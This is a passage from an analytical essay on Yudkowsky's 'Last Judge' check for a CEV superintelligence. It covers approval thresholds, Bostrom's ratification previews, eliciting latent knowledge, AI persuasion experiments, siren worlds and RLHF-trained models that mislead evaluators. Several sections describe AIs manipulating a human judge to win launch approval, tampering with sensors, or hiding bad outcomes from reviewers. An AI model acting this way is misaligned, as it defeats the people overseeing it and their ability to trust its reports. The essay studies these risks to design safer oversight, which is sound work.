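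The earlier arithmetic can show how much evidence this judge ignores. Suppose that victims who want to escape appear in 90 percent of bad futures and 10 percent of good ones. A judge who starts at 50 percent and notices such victims should become 90 percent confident that the future is bad. A judge who treats the reaction only as shock reaches just 51 percent. The mistake in the training was teaching the judge to discount the feeling without first asking what it was about.

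History gives as much reason to fear that the judge will feel too little horror as too much. Yudkowsky recalls that slavery once seemed normal and harmless to the people who lived with it, and suggests that later generations may see keeping chimpanzees in cages, or even sending children to school, as we now see slavery. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably guilty of some serious wrong without knowing it. He reasons that most other societies have been, and that there are so many ways to be horribly wrong that at least one probably applies to us, even if each is unlikely. A judge is therefore most likely to approve an atrocity calmly if it continues one that people commit now.

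One could train judges on past cases and check that they condemn the slavery of 1800 and accept the marriages of 2000. That would catch people who are disgusted by everything or by nothing. But the examiners would mark the answers by present-day values, so the exercise can't reveal an error that judges and examiners share.

### When to approve

An uncertain judge still has to answer 1 or 0. Let p be the probability that the future is good, G the value of a good future, B the value of a bad one and N the value of stopping. The judge should approve when

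p × G + (1 − p) × B > N,

which is the same as p > (N − B)/(G − B).

Suppose extinction is worth 0 and a good future, G, is worth 100. If N, the value of stopping, is 30, then stopping is as good as a 30 percent chance of reaching an equally good future some other way and a 70 percent chance of extinction. A wrongful veto then loses 70, the difference between the good future and stopping. If a bad future means extinction, a wrongful approval loses 30, and the judge should approve once p, the probability that the future is good, exceeds 30 percent. If a bad future is worth −900, a wrongful approval loses 930, and p must exceed 93 percent.

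| Value of a bad future (B) | Needed p if N = 0 | Needed p if N = 30 | Needed p if N = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any chance above 0% | 30% | 80% |
| −100 | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| −900 | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| −10,000 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

Yudkowsky's 2023 note on Arbital suggests how low B might be. To explain the flaw that Cederborg found, he supposes a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing existing. On this scale that is −10,000. B is an average over all the bad futures that might lie behind a preview, and not all of them would be hells. If 9 percent are hells of this kind and the rest are extinction, B is −900. If only 1 percent are, B is −100, and the needed p is still 65 percent.

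Ruling out hells is therefore the most useful thing a judge can do. If the judge can be sure that any hidden failure would end in extinction at worst, the threshold drops from 93 percent to 30, even with no new evidence that the future is good. Signs of victims who want to escape matter more here than odd customs. Shock by itself would almost never change the verdict. It lowers p from 50 percent to 49, and both figures are high enough to approve if B is 0 and far too low if B is −900, as it was before the judge looked.

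Some people will reject the rule because it accepts a risk of hell if the possible good is large enough. They might say that nobody may impose such a risk on everyone else, whatever the odds. The rule also gives the judge a lot of discretion, since a judge who dislikes peaceful futures can call them a catastrophe and enter a very low B. The designers could prevent this by fixing the values in advance, but that would be another way of steering.

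### "No worse off than before"

Everything on the right-hand side of the rule depends on N, and Yudkowsky's assurance that a no leaves humanity "no worse off than before" doesn't establish how high N is. If the machine has only calculated, a veto leaves people roughly where they would have been had nobody built it. But in the same essay Yudkowsky warned that the Earth was "currently" on course to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces, with an unknown deadline, so by his own account N was close to 0.

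How much this matters depends on B. If the worst outcome is extinction, lowering N from 30 to 0 reduces the required p from 30 percent to almost nothing, and the judge should approve any design with a real chance of success. If B is −900, the same change reduces it only from 93 percent to 90. Someone who fears a future far worse than extinction can therefore misjudge how much would be lost by stopping and still set nearly the right threshold for p.

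Yudkowsky's assurance makes more sense as a claim about the programmers' right to decline, but that right fits a judge less well. The judge is choosing between two futures on behalf of everyone who will live in either, whereas a programmer who declines is refusing to contribute labour to a project. It is hard to see why, for the judge, a loss of 70 by veto should count for less than the same loss by approval.

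A veto also can't return anyone to "before", because other builders carry on while the judge deliberates. The world it preserves has its own victims, and if Williams is right, some of them suffer wrongs that the judge doesn't notice. A veto in 1800 would have spared Americans the shock of life in 2000 but left slavery in place.

N also changes from one try to the next. A veto on the first of three tries leaves two more chances, so stopping is worth more on the first try than on the last. The same preview could therefore deserve a veto on the first try and approval on the third, if the judge is equally confident in it both times. That is a large assumption, because earlier vetoes are evidence that the team is incompetent.

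The judge's general outlook affects both sides of the comparison. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) cites international polls in which most people thought the world was getting worse, and suggests that this pessimism may be unjustified. A judge who shares it will tend to underrate N and so approve too readily. The same judge may also see every unfamiliar custom in the preview as decline, underrate p, and veto too readily. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

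## What the judge is shown

The approval rule depends on the judge's estimate that the future is good, which depends on the preview. Yudkowsky's essay has the judge "peek" at the outcome but doesn't describe what the judge sees. Bostrom describes this in some detail in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, where he calls the idea ratification.

### Ratification

Bostrom asks whether people should review an AI's plans before it carries them out. For an oracle, a system that only answers questions, people do this automatically, because they decide what to do with its answers. The question is open for a sovereign, a system that acts on the world by itself to pursue long-term goals. A machine that carried out CEV would be a sovereign.

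In Bostrom's example, before launching the sovereign, the builders make a separate oracle whose only job is to forecast what the sovereign would do. The oracle may not foresee much detail, but it should do better than people could. Bostrom remarks that we would be crazy to run the sovereign's code if even a superintelligence could predict nothing about what it would do.

The oracle then gives its operator tools for exploring the forecast. It could show pictures of the future, and statistics on how many sentient beings will be alive at different times, with their average, highest and lowest well-being. It could write intimate biographies of a few randomly chosen individuals. It could also raise things the operator hadn't thought to ask about but would consider relevant. If the forecast shows a ruined future, the builders scrap the code and try something else. Bostrom would give the reviewer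 a simple veto, which she could use only a few times before the project ended. A note refers readers to Yudkowsky's Last Judge.

Using a separate oracle has an advantage over asking the sovereign to describe its own plans. A sovereign that is mistaken about what people want may describe the future in terms of that mistake, which the oracle need not share. But the oracle is only partly independent, because the same team would probably build both machines and could make the same error in each, for instance about which beings are sentient.

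Bostrom sets aside the dangers of building the oracle, but one of them limits the preview. An AI that predicts a person's life in enough detail might create a conscious copy of that person, who would live through whatever the biography describes. Bostrom suggests the biographies could describe imaginary, representative people. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that forbidding conscious simulations might bias the predictions, especially on moral questions such as which simulations count as conscious.

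### What to leave out

Yudkowsky writes of a future with trillions, quadrillions or octillions of lives. One person can learn about very few of them, so someone or something has to choose which.

Choosing at random works well for common problems. If one person in ten is miserable, 29 random biographies have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, however large the population. If one in a thousand is miserable, the judge needs about 3,000 biographies for the same chance, which at an hour each would take more than a year of eight-hour days. If one in a million is miserable, those 3,000 biographies have only a 0.3 percent chance of including any of them, though in a population of a quadrillion they would number a billion people.

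Bostrom's figure for the lowest well-being would help here, because it covers every being the oracle counts and so could reveal a single victim. But if the oracle mistook the artificial persons in Arbital's slave-owning future for tools, it would leave them out of both the statistics and the biographies without lying.

The oracle could instead present the future's rules. Yudkowsky thought a good future might run on a small set of background rules that people could learn in a reasonable time, which would make it easier to understand than any modern legal system. A judge could read all of them, but a short rule can have consequences its wording doesn't suggest. Yudkowsky imagines a selfish majority adopting the rule that people may do anything they want with their computing power. This looks like an ordinary property right, but it would also let them create and torture innocent minds.

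Yudkowsky also expects an AI to predict only abstract properties of the outcome. It might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of extrapolated humanity would agree on some proposition, but it could not foresee that you will walk into a barbershop in Spokane five years from now. Any pictures or biographies shown to the judge would therefore only illustrate what could happen, and their vividness might make the forecast seem more certain than it is.

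If the oracle foresees several possible futures, showing the judge only the likeliest could be badly misleading. Improbable futures are the easiest to leave out of a summary, but they can change the right verdict. Suppose the oracle gives a 97 percent chance to a good future and a 3 percent chance to a hell 100 times as bad as the good future is good. On the scale used earlier, where a good future is worth 100 and stopping is worth 30, launching is worth 97 − 300 = −203. The judge should veto, but would probably approve after seeing an accurate picture of only the likeliest future.

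### Report, tour or interview

The designers could decide the preview's format before the AI runs. They could use a fixed report to answer the same questions about every design: how many people are alive after a thousand years, what the worst-off endure, whether they can leave, and whether anyone can still change the rules. The judge might read it in an afternoon, and the AI could not adapt it to the judge's reactions. But it would cover only what the designers had thought of. A committee writing such a list in 1800 would probably have asked about harvests, war and religion, but would not have asked about nuclear weapons.

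On a guided tour, the AI chooses what to point out, so it can raise matters that nobody knew to ask about. The choice depends on the AI's goals. Yudkowsky argued that even an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, needs goals to decide how to think and to pick one answer out of all possible ones. Katja Grace (2014) quotes this old passage in *Superintelligence 15*, a note for her online reading group on Bostrom's book. An honest guide with a mistaken idea of what matters will leave out things that do matter. A guide that wants approval can do much worse, and a long tour gives it more time to manipulate the judge.

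Free questioning lets judges follow their own suspicions, but it could last for weeks, and the AI would learn something about the judge's worries from every question. Judges also can't ask about what they can't conceive of. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer Fred would never think to ask about paperclips, though one picture of a solar system full of them would be enough to make him veto it.

The designers could combine all of these, starting with the fixed report so that the judge knows the basic figures before the AI begins to direct the judge's attention. A judge who finds sufficient reason to veto could stop there. The judge would then be exposed to the AI longest when considering the futures that look best, which is where a misled judge does the most harm.

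The designers must also decide whether the AI should give reasons. A judge needs reasons to tell whether people in the preview changed their values because they learned something. But Yudkowsky guessed that a CEV that argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, would hurt people, who ought to invent their own philosophies. Giving the reasons to one judge, who may pass on only a single bit, would at least keep them from everyone else.

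### Sponsors who have seen the answer

Bostrom thinks it prudent on balance to use a preview if one is available, but he sees drawbacks even in an accurate one. Rival factions might all accept CEV because each expects a wiser humanity to share its views. If they could see the result in advance, the losers would have a reason to fight. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Both can agree to let an AI settle the matter from the evidence, and will do so more easily if the AI hasn't yet produced an answer or doesn't tell them what it is.

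Bostrom also worries that sponsors of an AI built to do what is morally right, rather than what humanity would want, might lose their resolve if they saw all the sacrifices morality required. He worries too that reviewers who could send back every draft they disliked might leave humanity a future with no surprises and little room to grow. A veto that can't adjust details reduces the second danger, as does a preview that leaves out most of them.

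Grace replied to these worries in her March 2015 notes on Bostrom's chapter. She thought the drawbacks and benefits were "wildly out of line", because people who believe their AI has a substantial chance of destroying the world will not give up an effective check just because it might prompt the sponsors to demand a bigger share. She considered avoiding catastrophe far more important than getting sponsors to do what you want rather than what they would want if they knew more.

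How far the preview's benefit exceeds its harm depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose a design has a 70 percent chance of being good, and one time in five the sponsors see a good outcome and spoil a fifth of its value, or 20 points. The preview then lowers the expected value by 0.7 × 0.2 × 20 = 2.8 points. Suppose it also catches half of the bad designs, which is 15 percent of all designs. If those would have caused extinction, worth 0, stopping them adds 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 points. If they would have led to a future worth −900, stopping them adds 0.15 × 930 = 139.5 points.

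Grace is clearly right in the second case. In the first, the gain is less than twice the loss, and it disappears if stopping only leaves the world to the next careless builder. A judge who wrongly rejected one good design in ten would lose 0.7 × 0.1 × 70 = 4.9 points, more than the greedy sponsors do. When extinction is the worst possible result, launching without looking is the better choice on these figures.

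Grace also suggested that if a preview removes useful ignorance, the project could replace some of it with randomness. For example, a lottery held after the review could assign the sponsors their places in the future, so none of them would know which life to defend. That would discourage selfish objections, but it would not stop believers from objecting if they learned that everyone ends up an atheist, since they would object wherever the lottery put them. A Last Judge avoids the problem more simply because the sponsors never see the preview. They learn only that one person found the outcome acceptable if the result is a 1.

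She worried more about whether people could do the reviewing at all. A programming team might oversee a single AI for the brief time before it takes over the world, but people could not keep overseeing trillions of AIs, each smarter and faster than a human. Ratification happens only once, which keeps it within this limit but also means no later review will catch what the preview missed.

### What the AI doesn't know to mention

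Grace's strongest objection is that a preview may fail even if the AI is doing its best to help. Grace imagines an AI that understands human values fairly well, though not completely, and tries hard to explain its plans. The future is large and complicated compared with a human brain, so the AI has to summarise. Because it mostly understands what people want, whatever ruins the future is probably a subtle detail. The judge will notice that detail only if the AI points it out, which it will do only if it suspects that people might mind. An AI that doesn't know how it is wrong about human values won't suspect this.

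A preview therefore helps with subtle errors only if the AI knows the relevant fact and is unsure how people will feel about it. In her 2015 notes, Grace called such AIs a fairly narrow part of the range of possible AIs.

The objection applies to some failures more than others. The table assumes an honest AI that understands human values imperfectly.

| What the future contains | Fixed report | Guided tour | Free questioning |
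|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips and no people | Obvious from the population count | Obvious | Obvious |
| A few miserable people | Visible in the lowest well-being | Shown if the AI expects objections | Found by asking about the worst-off |
| Miserable beings that the AI takes for tools | Missing | Missing | Found only by asking about the tools |
| No liberty, and an AI that doesn't know people value it | Visible only if the designers listed liberty | Missing | Found only if the judge thinks of it |
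| A strange but good custom | Probably missing | Shown prominently | Found by asking about daily life |

The guided tour does badly in the last two rows. An AI trying to show the judge anything upsetting will start with the strange custom, because it knows such customs upset people. It will not mention the missing liberty, because it doesn't know anyone would look for it. The judge could then veto a good future because of the custom or approve a bad one because nothing in it seemed wrong.

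Yudkowsky represents human psychology as hundreds of separate drives and imagines designers who give an AI rough versions of ten. The AI disregards the rest. If the oracle relies on the same ten to decide what is worth reporting, it will leave out the same things the sovereign neglects.

Bostrom gives some reason to doubt that an oracle would be so ignorant. Earlier in the book, he argues that a superintelligence should easily come to understand human intentions, and that the danger is an AI that knows what people meant and doesn't care. If he is right, a sovereign could have bad goals while an oracle, built to inform people, understood why they would object. Grace's narrow range would then be much wider. She could answer that a team able to make an oracle use this understanding faithfully could have done the same with the sovereign, so the preview would reveal few problems.

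That answer leaves out how much easier the oracle's task is than the sovereign's. To decide what to tell a judge, the oracle has to predict what today's people would consider relevant once they heard it. This is extrapolation at Yudkowsky's short distance, whereas the sovereign may have to work out wishes that its makers could not understand. The team could also test the oracle by having it brief someone about an unfamiliar country, sending that person there, and asking afterwards what the briefing should have mentioned. Good results would show that the oracle can pick out what matters in a society of living humans, though not necessarily in a transformed one.

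Grace's objection has less force against the errors Bostrom mostly had in mind. He says ratification is mainly meant to reduce the chance of a catastrophic mistake, such as an error in the source code, rather than to perfect every detail. An oracle could report an outcome like human extinction without understanding human values.

### When the report differs from the prediction

An AI might also predict a disaster and report something else. Researchers study a general form of this problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is what a system has worked out to do its task but doesn't necessarily reveal. For example, a video model may infer the positions and speeds of objects to predict the next frame, as Paul Christiano says in the abstract of a talk that Adrian Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

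*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that learns to predict what cameras and other sensors will record. A planning program then searches for actions whose predicted recordings people would like. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy humans whatever was happening. The model "knows" about the tampering, and people would change their minds about the plan if they knew too. The problem is how to train the model to tell them about it.

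A Last Judge looking at Bostrom's pictures is in the same position as the people watching the cameras. The danger is again greatest if the designers search for a future whose preview the judge will like. If the AI instead works out humanity's volition without regard to the preview, and the judge looks only once, nothing favours misleading pictures, though the AI may still produce them by accident.

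Training the AI on questions whose answers the trainers can check, and rewarding it for correct answers, would not ensure that it is honest. A system that reports what it predicts would do as well in this training as one that reports what a human would judge to be true, because the two give the same answers wherever human judgment is correct. They may give different answers about the far future, which nobody can check. Friedl and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is perfect.

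Their theorem rules out certainty, so such training might still produce an honest agent most of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on the stakes. Suppose the judge initially thinks good and bad futures are equally likely, and is 90 percent sure that the oracle is honest. An honest oracle reveals every bad future, and a dishonest one makes every future look good. Out of 100 good futures and 100 bad ones, the 100 good ones and 10 of the bad ones produce a good preview. The judge can then be at most 100/110, or about 91 percent, confident that a future is good, however good the preview looks. If a good future is worth 100, a bad one −900 and stopping 30, approval requires 93 percent confidence, so no preview would justify it.

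The theorem also doesn't cover methods that look inside the system. Some researchers look for patterns in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a question and giving an answer. They hope these patterns track the truth even if the answer doesn't. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced 12 datasets and a set of language models trained to make systematic errors, so that researchers could test such methods against known answers. Researchers couldn't check a forecast of a whole civilisation this way, so they would have to assume that a pattern found on checkable questions still tracks the truth. EleutherAI, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, says there is no surefire way to recover what a system knows and people don't, and that the most common approach is still some version of asking the model.

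In his talk abstract, Christiano claims that eliciting a model's knowledge would do much to make powerful AI safe to deploy, even if researchers managed it only in easy cases, where it is fairly clear what the model knows and how to explain it to a human. For a Last Judge, the easy cases might include whether anyone is alive, whether the pictures are fake, and whether people are trying to escape. A judge who got reliable answers to those questions could rule out many of the worst futures, and would then need much less confidence that the future is good to approve it.

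Even a perfectly honest oracle would not resolve Grace's objection, because the judge might not ask the right question. A judge could ask fifty questions about health, war and freedom, get a true answer to each, and never ask whether the people in the pictures are conscious.

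## Whether the judge can be manipulated or harmed by looking

A preview could impair the judge's judgement. This would be worse than the judge failing to think of the right question, because a judge who misses a question can still weigh the answers sensibly. It could happen in three ways. The AI may be trying to get a yes and argue for it. Even if it isn't, its makers may have kept the kinds of report that people approve of and dropped the rest. Or the simulated future may contain something that harms any mind that views it, which Arbital calls a cognitive hazard.

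### An AI that wants a yes

An AI seeks the judge's approval if its launch would advance its goals and it chooses what to say accordingly. This motive can arise without anyone intending it. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will get far more of them if the judge approves its launch. It can predict how the judge would react to each thing it might say, say whatever is most likely to win approval, and use the judge's actual reaction to improve its next prediction. It may never need to lie, because a future with trillions of lives contains enough true stories to support either verdict.

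An AI with good goals also has a motive to manipulate the judge. If it correctly predicts that its launch would end disease and war, it has reason to talk the judge out of vetoing that future because of some odd custom in it. The judge therefore can't tell whether a future is good from how hard the AI argues for it or how certain the judge feels. The simulated voters might also shape their answers to pass the judge's check if they foresaw it, so Arbital proposes deleting any concern about the check from their minds.

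Current AIs are good at persuading people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a commercial AI model or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who researched the issues beforehand, practised, and could win bonuses of £1,000.

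In the two studies that involved debaters, the AIs moved people about 14 points more than the comparison chat did, and the debaters moved them 6 points less than the AIs. Coaching then let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments, but they still moved people 4 points less than the AI did. Across the experiments on policy, 48 percent of participants who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

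The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it said more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

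A Last Judge's situation would be very different from these studies. The persuaders were models from 2025 and early 2026, the topics were ordinary, and a shift of 14 points is far from control over someone's mind. A superintelligence would presumably be much more persuasive. But a judge would be on guard, would care more than a survey participant, and could take months to decide. Knowing that the speaker is a machine may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The participants could also draw on a lifetime's knowledge of their society to argue back, while a judge would know nothing about the predicted future except what the AI supplied.

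Humans did better in an earlier comparison, *This House Debates AI*, in which Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, won 51.2 percent of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five independent raters judged each debate. But the danger to a Last Judge would come from an AI that can change the mind of the person it is talking to, which is a different skill from winning a debate in front of raters.

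### Futures chosen for looking good

A judge can also be deceived when no AI is trying to deceive anyone, though the usual explanation starts with a hostile AI that its makers have locked down. The AI must describe futures honestly and faithfully bring about the one the judge approves. It can choose only which future to offer, so it picks one that passes every inspection the judge can think of and hides as much misery as possible where the judge won't look. Writers on AI alignment call this a siren world. It might look wrong and frightening at first, but as the judge looked closer, each doubt would turn into an insight about what makes life worth living, until the judge felt they had finally understood their own values.

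The argument doesn't depend on a hostile AI. The siren world is a possible future whether or not anybody designed it, so a program that searches enough futures for the one the judge would rate highest may find it. The same search also favours futures with no hidden cruelty in which all effort goes into looking good. On any test of happiness that relies on appearances, a population of smiling puppets that constantly displayed happiness could outscore happy people, who don't spend their days displaying it.

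The risk depends on how many futures the program searches and how it picks one. Suppose, for illustration, that one future in a thousand is good, and one in a million is bad but looks better to the judge than any good one. Suppose also that the judge approves both kinds and rejects the rest.

| Futures searched | Chance that the best-looking one is a siren | Chance that the first one to pass is a siren |
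|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.1% |

A search of 10,000 futures is almost certain to include a good one, so searching further for a better-looking one only adds risk. Taking the first future that passes avoids most of the danger. Another option is to build the candidates from a few large decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices produce 2²⁵, or about 34 million, futures. A siren depends on many details being exactly right, and 25 large choices are unlikely to produce them by accident. This approach fails if one of the choices is whether to switch on another AI that seeks the judge's approval.

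The table is based on the assumption that sirens look better than anything good, which nobody has shown. Looking good and being good usually go together, and a siren has to contain both the misery and the means of hiding it, so sirens may be extremely rare. If only one future in a billion were a siren, picking the best-looking of 10 million would select a siren about 1 percent of the time. Nobody knows the real proportion, so the argument supports limiting the search but doesn't show where the limit should be.

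Plain CEV involves no such search, but the same kind of selection could happen earlier, while the designers train the AI that writes the preview.

### Training on approval

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and trainers build an automatic scorer that imitates the ratings, then adjust the model so that its answers score higher. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, the training rewards those too.

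Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this in an early experiment with small models. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes each to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests on it. For each task, the researchers took 250 questions and compared the model's answers before and after training, without telling the evaluators which was which. After training, people approved the answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The evaluators also approved many more of the wrong ones:

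| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a scorer built for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, with a scorer built from general chatbot ratings | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, scored by the two easiest tests | 30% | 48% |

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Evaluators were also more often completely certain that its wrong answers were right. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that people tended to try.

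If a Last Judge did as badly as this, the verdict would be worth little. In the earlier example, the judge passed only 10 percent of the bad designs, and an approved design was good 69 percent of the time. If the judge passes 41 percent of the bad designs, that chance falls to 35 percent. If the judge passes 65 percent of them, it falls to 26 percent, not much better than the 20 percent chance before anyone looked.

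However, the experiment has serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found that the scorer in the reading task never saw the passage. The code also cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions, so on those questions it could only learn to sound right. They repaired one of the three set-ups by giving the scorer and the model the full text and switching to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, but they didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the score rose. They still accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects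 are probably much too large.

The flawed version may be closer to a Last Judge's situation than the repaired one, because people rating a preview of the distant future have no passage to check it against. If the designers train the oracle on people's reactions to such previews, they reward it for sounding right about things nobody can check. They would do better to train it on forecasts that people can check within a few years, and never on how a preview makes people feel, though this wouldn't guarantee honesty about longer-term forecasts. The models were small, the tasks were simple, and the evaluators had minutes rather than months.

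Looking inside the model may not reveal the problem. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations, and it did little better than guessing on the models trained with human feedback. The same kind of detector had scored 99.3 percent, on a scale where guessing scores 50, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Content that harms whoever looks

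Unlike a persuasive argument, a cognitive hazard would change the judge merely by being seen. Arbital mentions in one sentence, without an example, that a simulated future could be full of them. One might arise because, to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, the AI simulates minds that have had a very long time to develop. Those minds produce art, games, rituals and arguments that suit them, and they may have grown used to things that would overwhelm a person today, much as a population can live with an infection that is deadly to visitors. The preview could then show the judge some of this material, even though nobody intended it to affect the judge.

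Harm from looking could push the verdict either way, because a judge in rapture might approve anything and one in despair might veto anything. A hazard would not be evidence of a bad future, since a good civilisation with brilliant artists might produce more hazards than a miserable one.

It is unclear how seriously to take the risk that something the judge sees could take over their judgement. Flashing lights can cause seizures in some people with epilepsy, so an image can do more than inform, but no known image or text takes over the judgement of everyone who sees it. Such a thing is very unlikely to arise by accident, though the risk is higher if future people make them deliberately to influence one another. Ordinary distress seems much more likely. A judge who saw what became of their own children might be too upset to consider anything else.

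The hazard Arbital describes comes from looking at the internals of the computation, which is the most detailed view anyone could have. A table of population figures would pose almost none of that hazard. Bostrom's pictures and intimate biographies fall somewhere in between, and the features that make them informative also make them riskier.

### The sealed room

Arbital's one-bit verdict is also meant to contain these risks. The page suggests that the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off after a 0, killing the volunteer so that the programmers learn nothing else about the preview.

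The room protects the people outside it. Programmers who never learn what the future held have no details to object to, and a judge who has seen something hazardous can't pass it on. But the room doesn't limit how much the preview can show the judge, and the verdict depends on how that material affects the judge. An AI trying to get launched needs only a favorable one-bit verdict, which the room is designed to let out.

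The explosives go off after a veto, so they work best when the judge has already resisted the preview. If the preview corrupts the judge into approving, the output is a 1, the explosives don't go off, and the launch goes ahead.

The explosives bias the judge towards approval, because a judge who votes 0 dies and one who votes 1 walks out. Volunteers have presumably accepted this, but an undecided judge has a strong personal reason to approve, which a manipulative AI could exploit. If the programmers get three tries, two vetoes would also mean two deaths.

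The designers could remove the bias by treating the judge the same way after either verdict, for example by keeping them in comfortable isolation permanently. Isolation would protect the secret less reliably than killing them. It would also keep alive the only witness to any manipulation, although nobody could question the judge without learning something about the preview.

### Protecting the verdict

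The simplest defence is to show the judge less. Hackenburg and colleagues tested something similar when they held an AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, but it kept roughly 70 percent of its effect on people's attitudes. A shorter preview also leaves out more of what the judge needs to know.

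A report with a fixed set of questions may help more, because it limits what the AI can choose to say as well as how much. If the questions all call for numerical answers, an honest AI can give only one report about each future, even if it is trying to win the judge's approval. This wouldn't stop an AI that is willing to lie, and a large enough search could still find a terrible future with excellent numbers.

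A second AI could look for reasons to veto and show them to the judge. If it knows the whole predicted future, it can point out the misery hidden in a siren world, which a shorter preview or a more careful judge would miss. But an AI rewarded for every veto could also talk the judge out of a good future. If the same team built both AIs, both may overlook the same victims. A debate also exposes the judge to more material, which makes a cognitive hazard more likely to harm them.

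It is an open question whether a debate would favour the truth. Hackenburg's participants couldn't tell true claims from false ones, but each heard only one side, so a rebuttal might have helped them. Wen and colleagues list critique and debate among the ways AI might assist human evaluators, but note that researchers had tested few of these aids on subtle, misleading errors. The designers could make persuasion matter less by limiting the second AI to factual claims, such as that the workers on some page are conscious, which the first AI would have to confirm or deny. This helps only if at least one of the two AIs reports honestly.

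The designers could also have the AI write the report before anyone chooses the judge. The AI then couldn't tailor its words to the judge's history and fears or learn from the judge's reactions. But it may not need to, because a general approach can work on most kinds of people. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders held in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants. A general approach might also work on several judges at once. Writing the report early wouldn't protect against a hazard that harms any viewer, or against a future that a search selected for its general appeal.

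Delaying the verdict might protect the judge more. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of Hackenburg's participants rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge who looked, went home and voted ten months later might also have shaken off most of the persuasion. But the participants had spent those months among other people and other opinions, which a judge in a sealed room could not do. The judge would probably forget facts along with rhetoric, and notes would preserve both. The delay would also give other builders ten more months to work on their own systems.

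Judges could instead commit, before they look, to a written list of findings that will make them return a 0 whatever the AI says in the future's defence, such as people trying to escape. But a judge bound by the list can't accept a good reason that nobody anticipated, and the list is useless if the preview leaves out the victims.

Finally, the designers could measure how easily a judge is fooled. They could invent futures that contain known horrors, have the most persuasive people and AIs available present them as attractively as possible, and count how many the judge approves. The designers need to know in advance which futures are bad. Wen and colleagues could measure mistaken approval only because they knew which answers were wrong. The test can't include a superintelligence, so the real rate of wrongful approval could be much higher than the measured rate. But if a judge approves a third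 of these futures, that is enough reason to find another judge or a different kind of preview.

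## Which human should judge, and how many

A team that finds its judge too easy to fool has to look for a better one, but the 2004 essay gives little guidance on whom to choose. Yudkowsky wanted someone "chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness", whom the programmers would appoint. He didn't mention expertise or nationality.

### What tolerance selects for

The qualification follows from his belief that any good future will contain something horrifying. An intolerant judge would veto too many good futures. But someone slow to condemn strange customs is probably also slow to condemn real abuses, so choosing a tolerant judge may reduce wrongful vetoes but increase wrongful approvals.

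Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all designs are good. A strict judge vetoes 20 percent of the good designs and approves 10 percent of the bad ones, while a tolerant judge vetoes 5 percent of the good and approves 25 percent of the bad. On the scale used earlier, a wrongful veto loses 70 points, and a wrongful approval loses 30 if the bad future is extinction. The strict judge's mistakes lose an average of 8.5 points per design, and the tolerant judge's lose 5.5. If a bad future is worth −900, a wrongful approval loses 930, and the average losses become 53.5 and 118. In this example, the tolerant judge does better if extinction is the worst that can happen, but much worse if hells are possible.

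People also disagree about what tolerance is. In 1800, a white American who wanted each state's white voters to decide whether black people were persons might have seemed more broad-minded than an abolitionist who wanted one answer everywhere. As Last Judge, he might have treated Arbital's slave-owning future as a matter of local custom. The judge needs to tolerate unfamiliar ways of life but not mistreatment, and a reputation for open-mindedness is evidence only of tolerance for the unfamiliar. The judge also needs the nerve to return a 0 to people who have worked on the project for years, and easy-going people may lack it.

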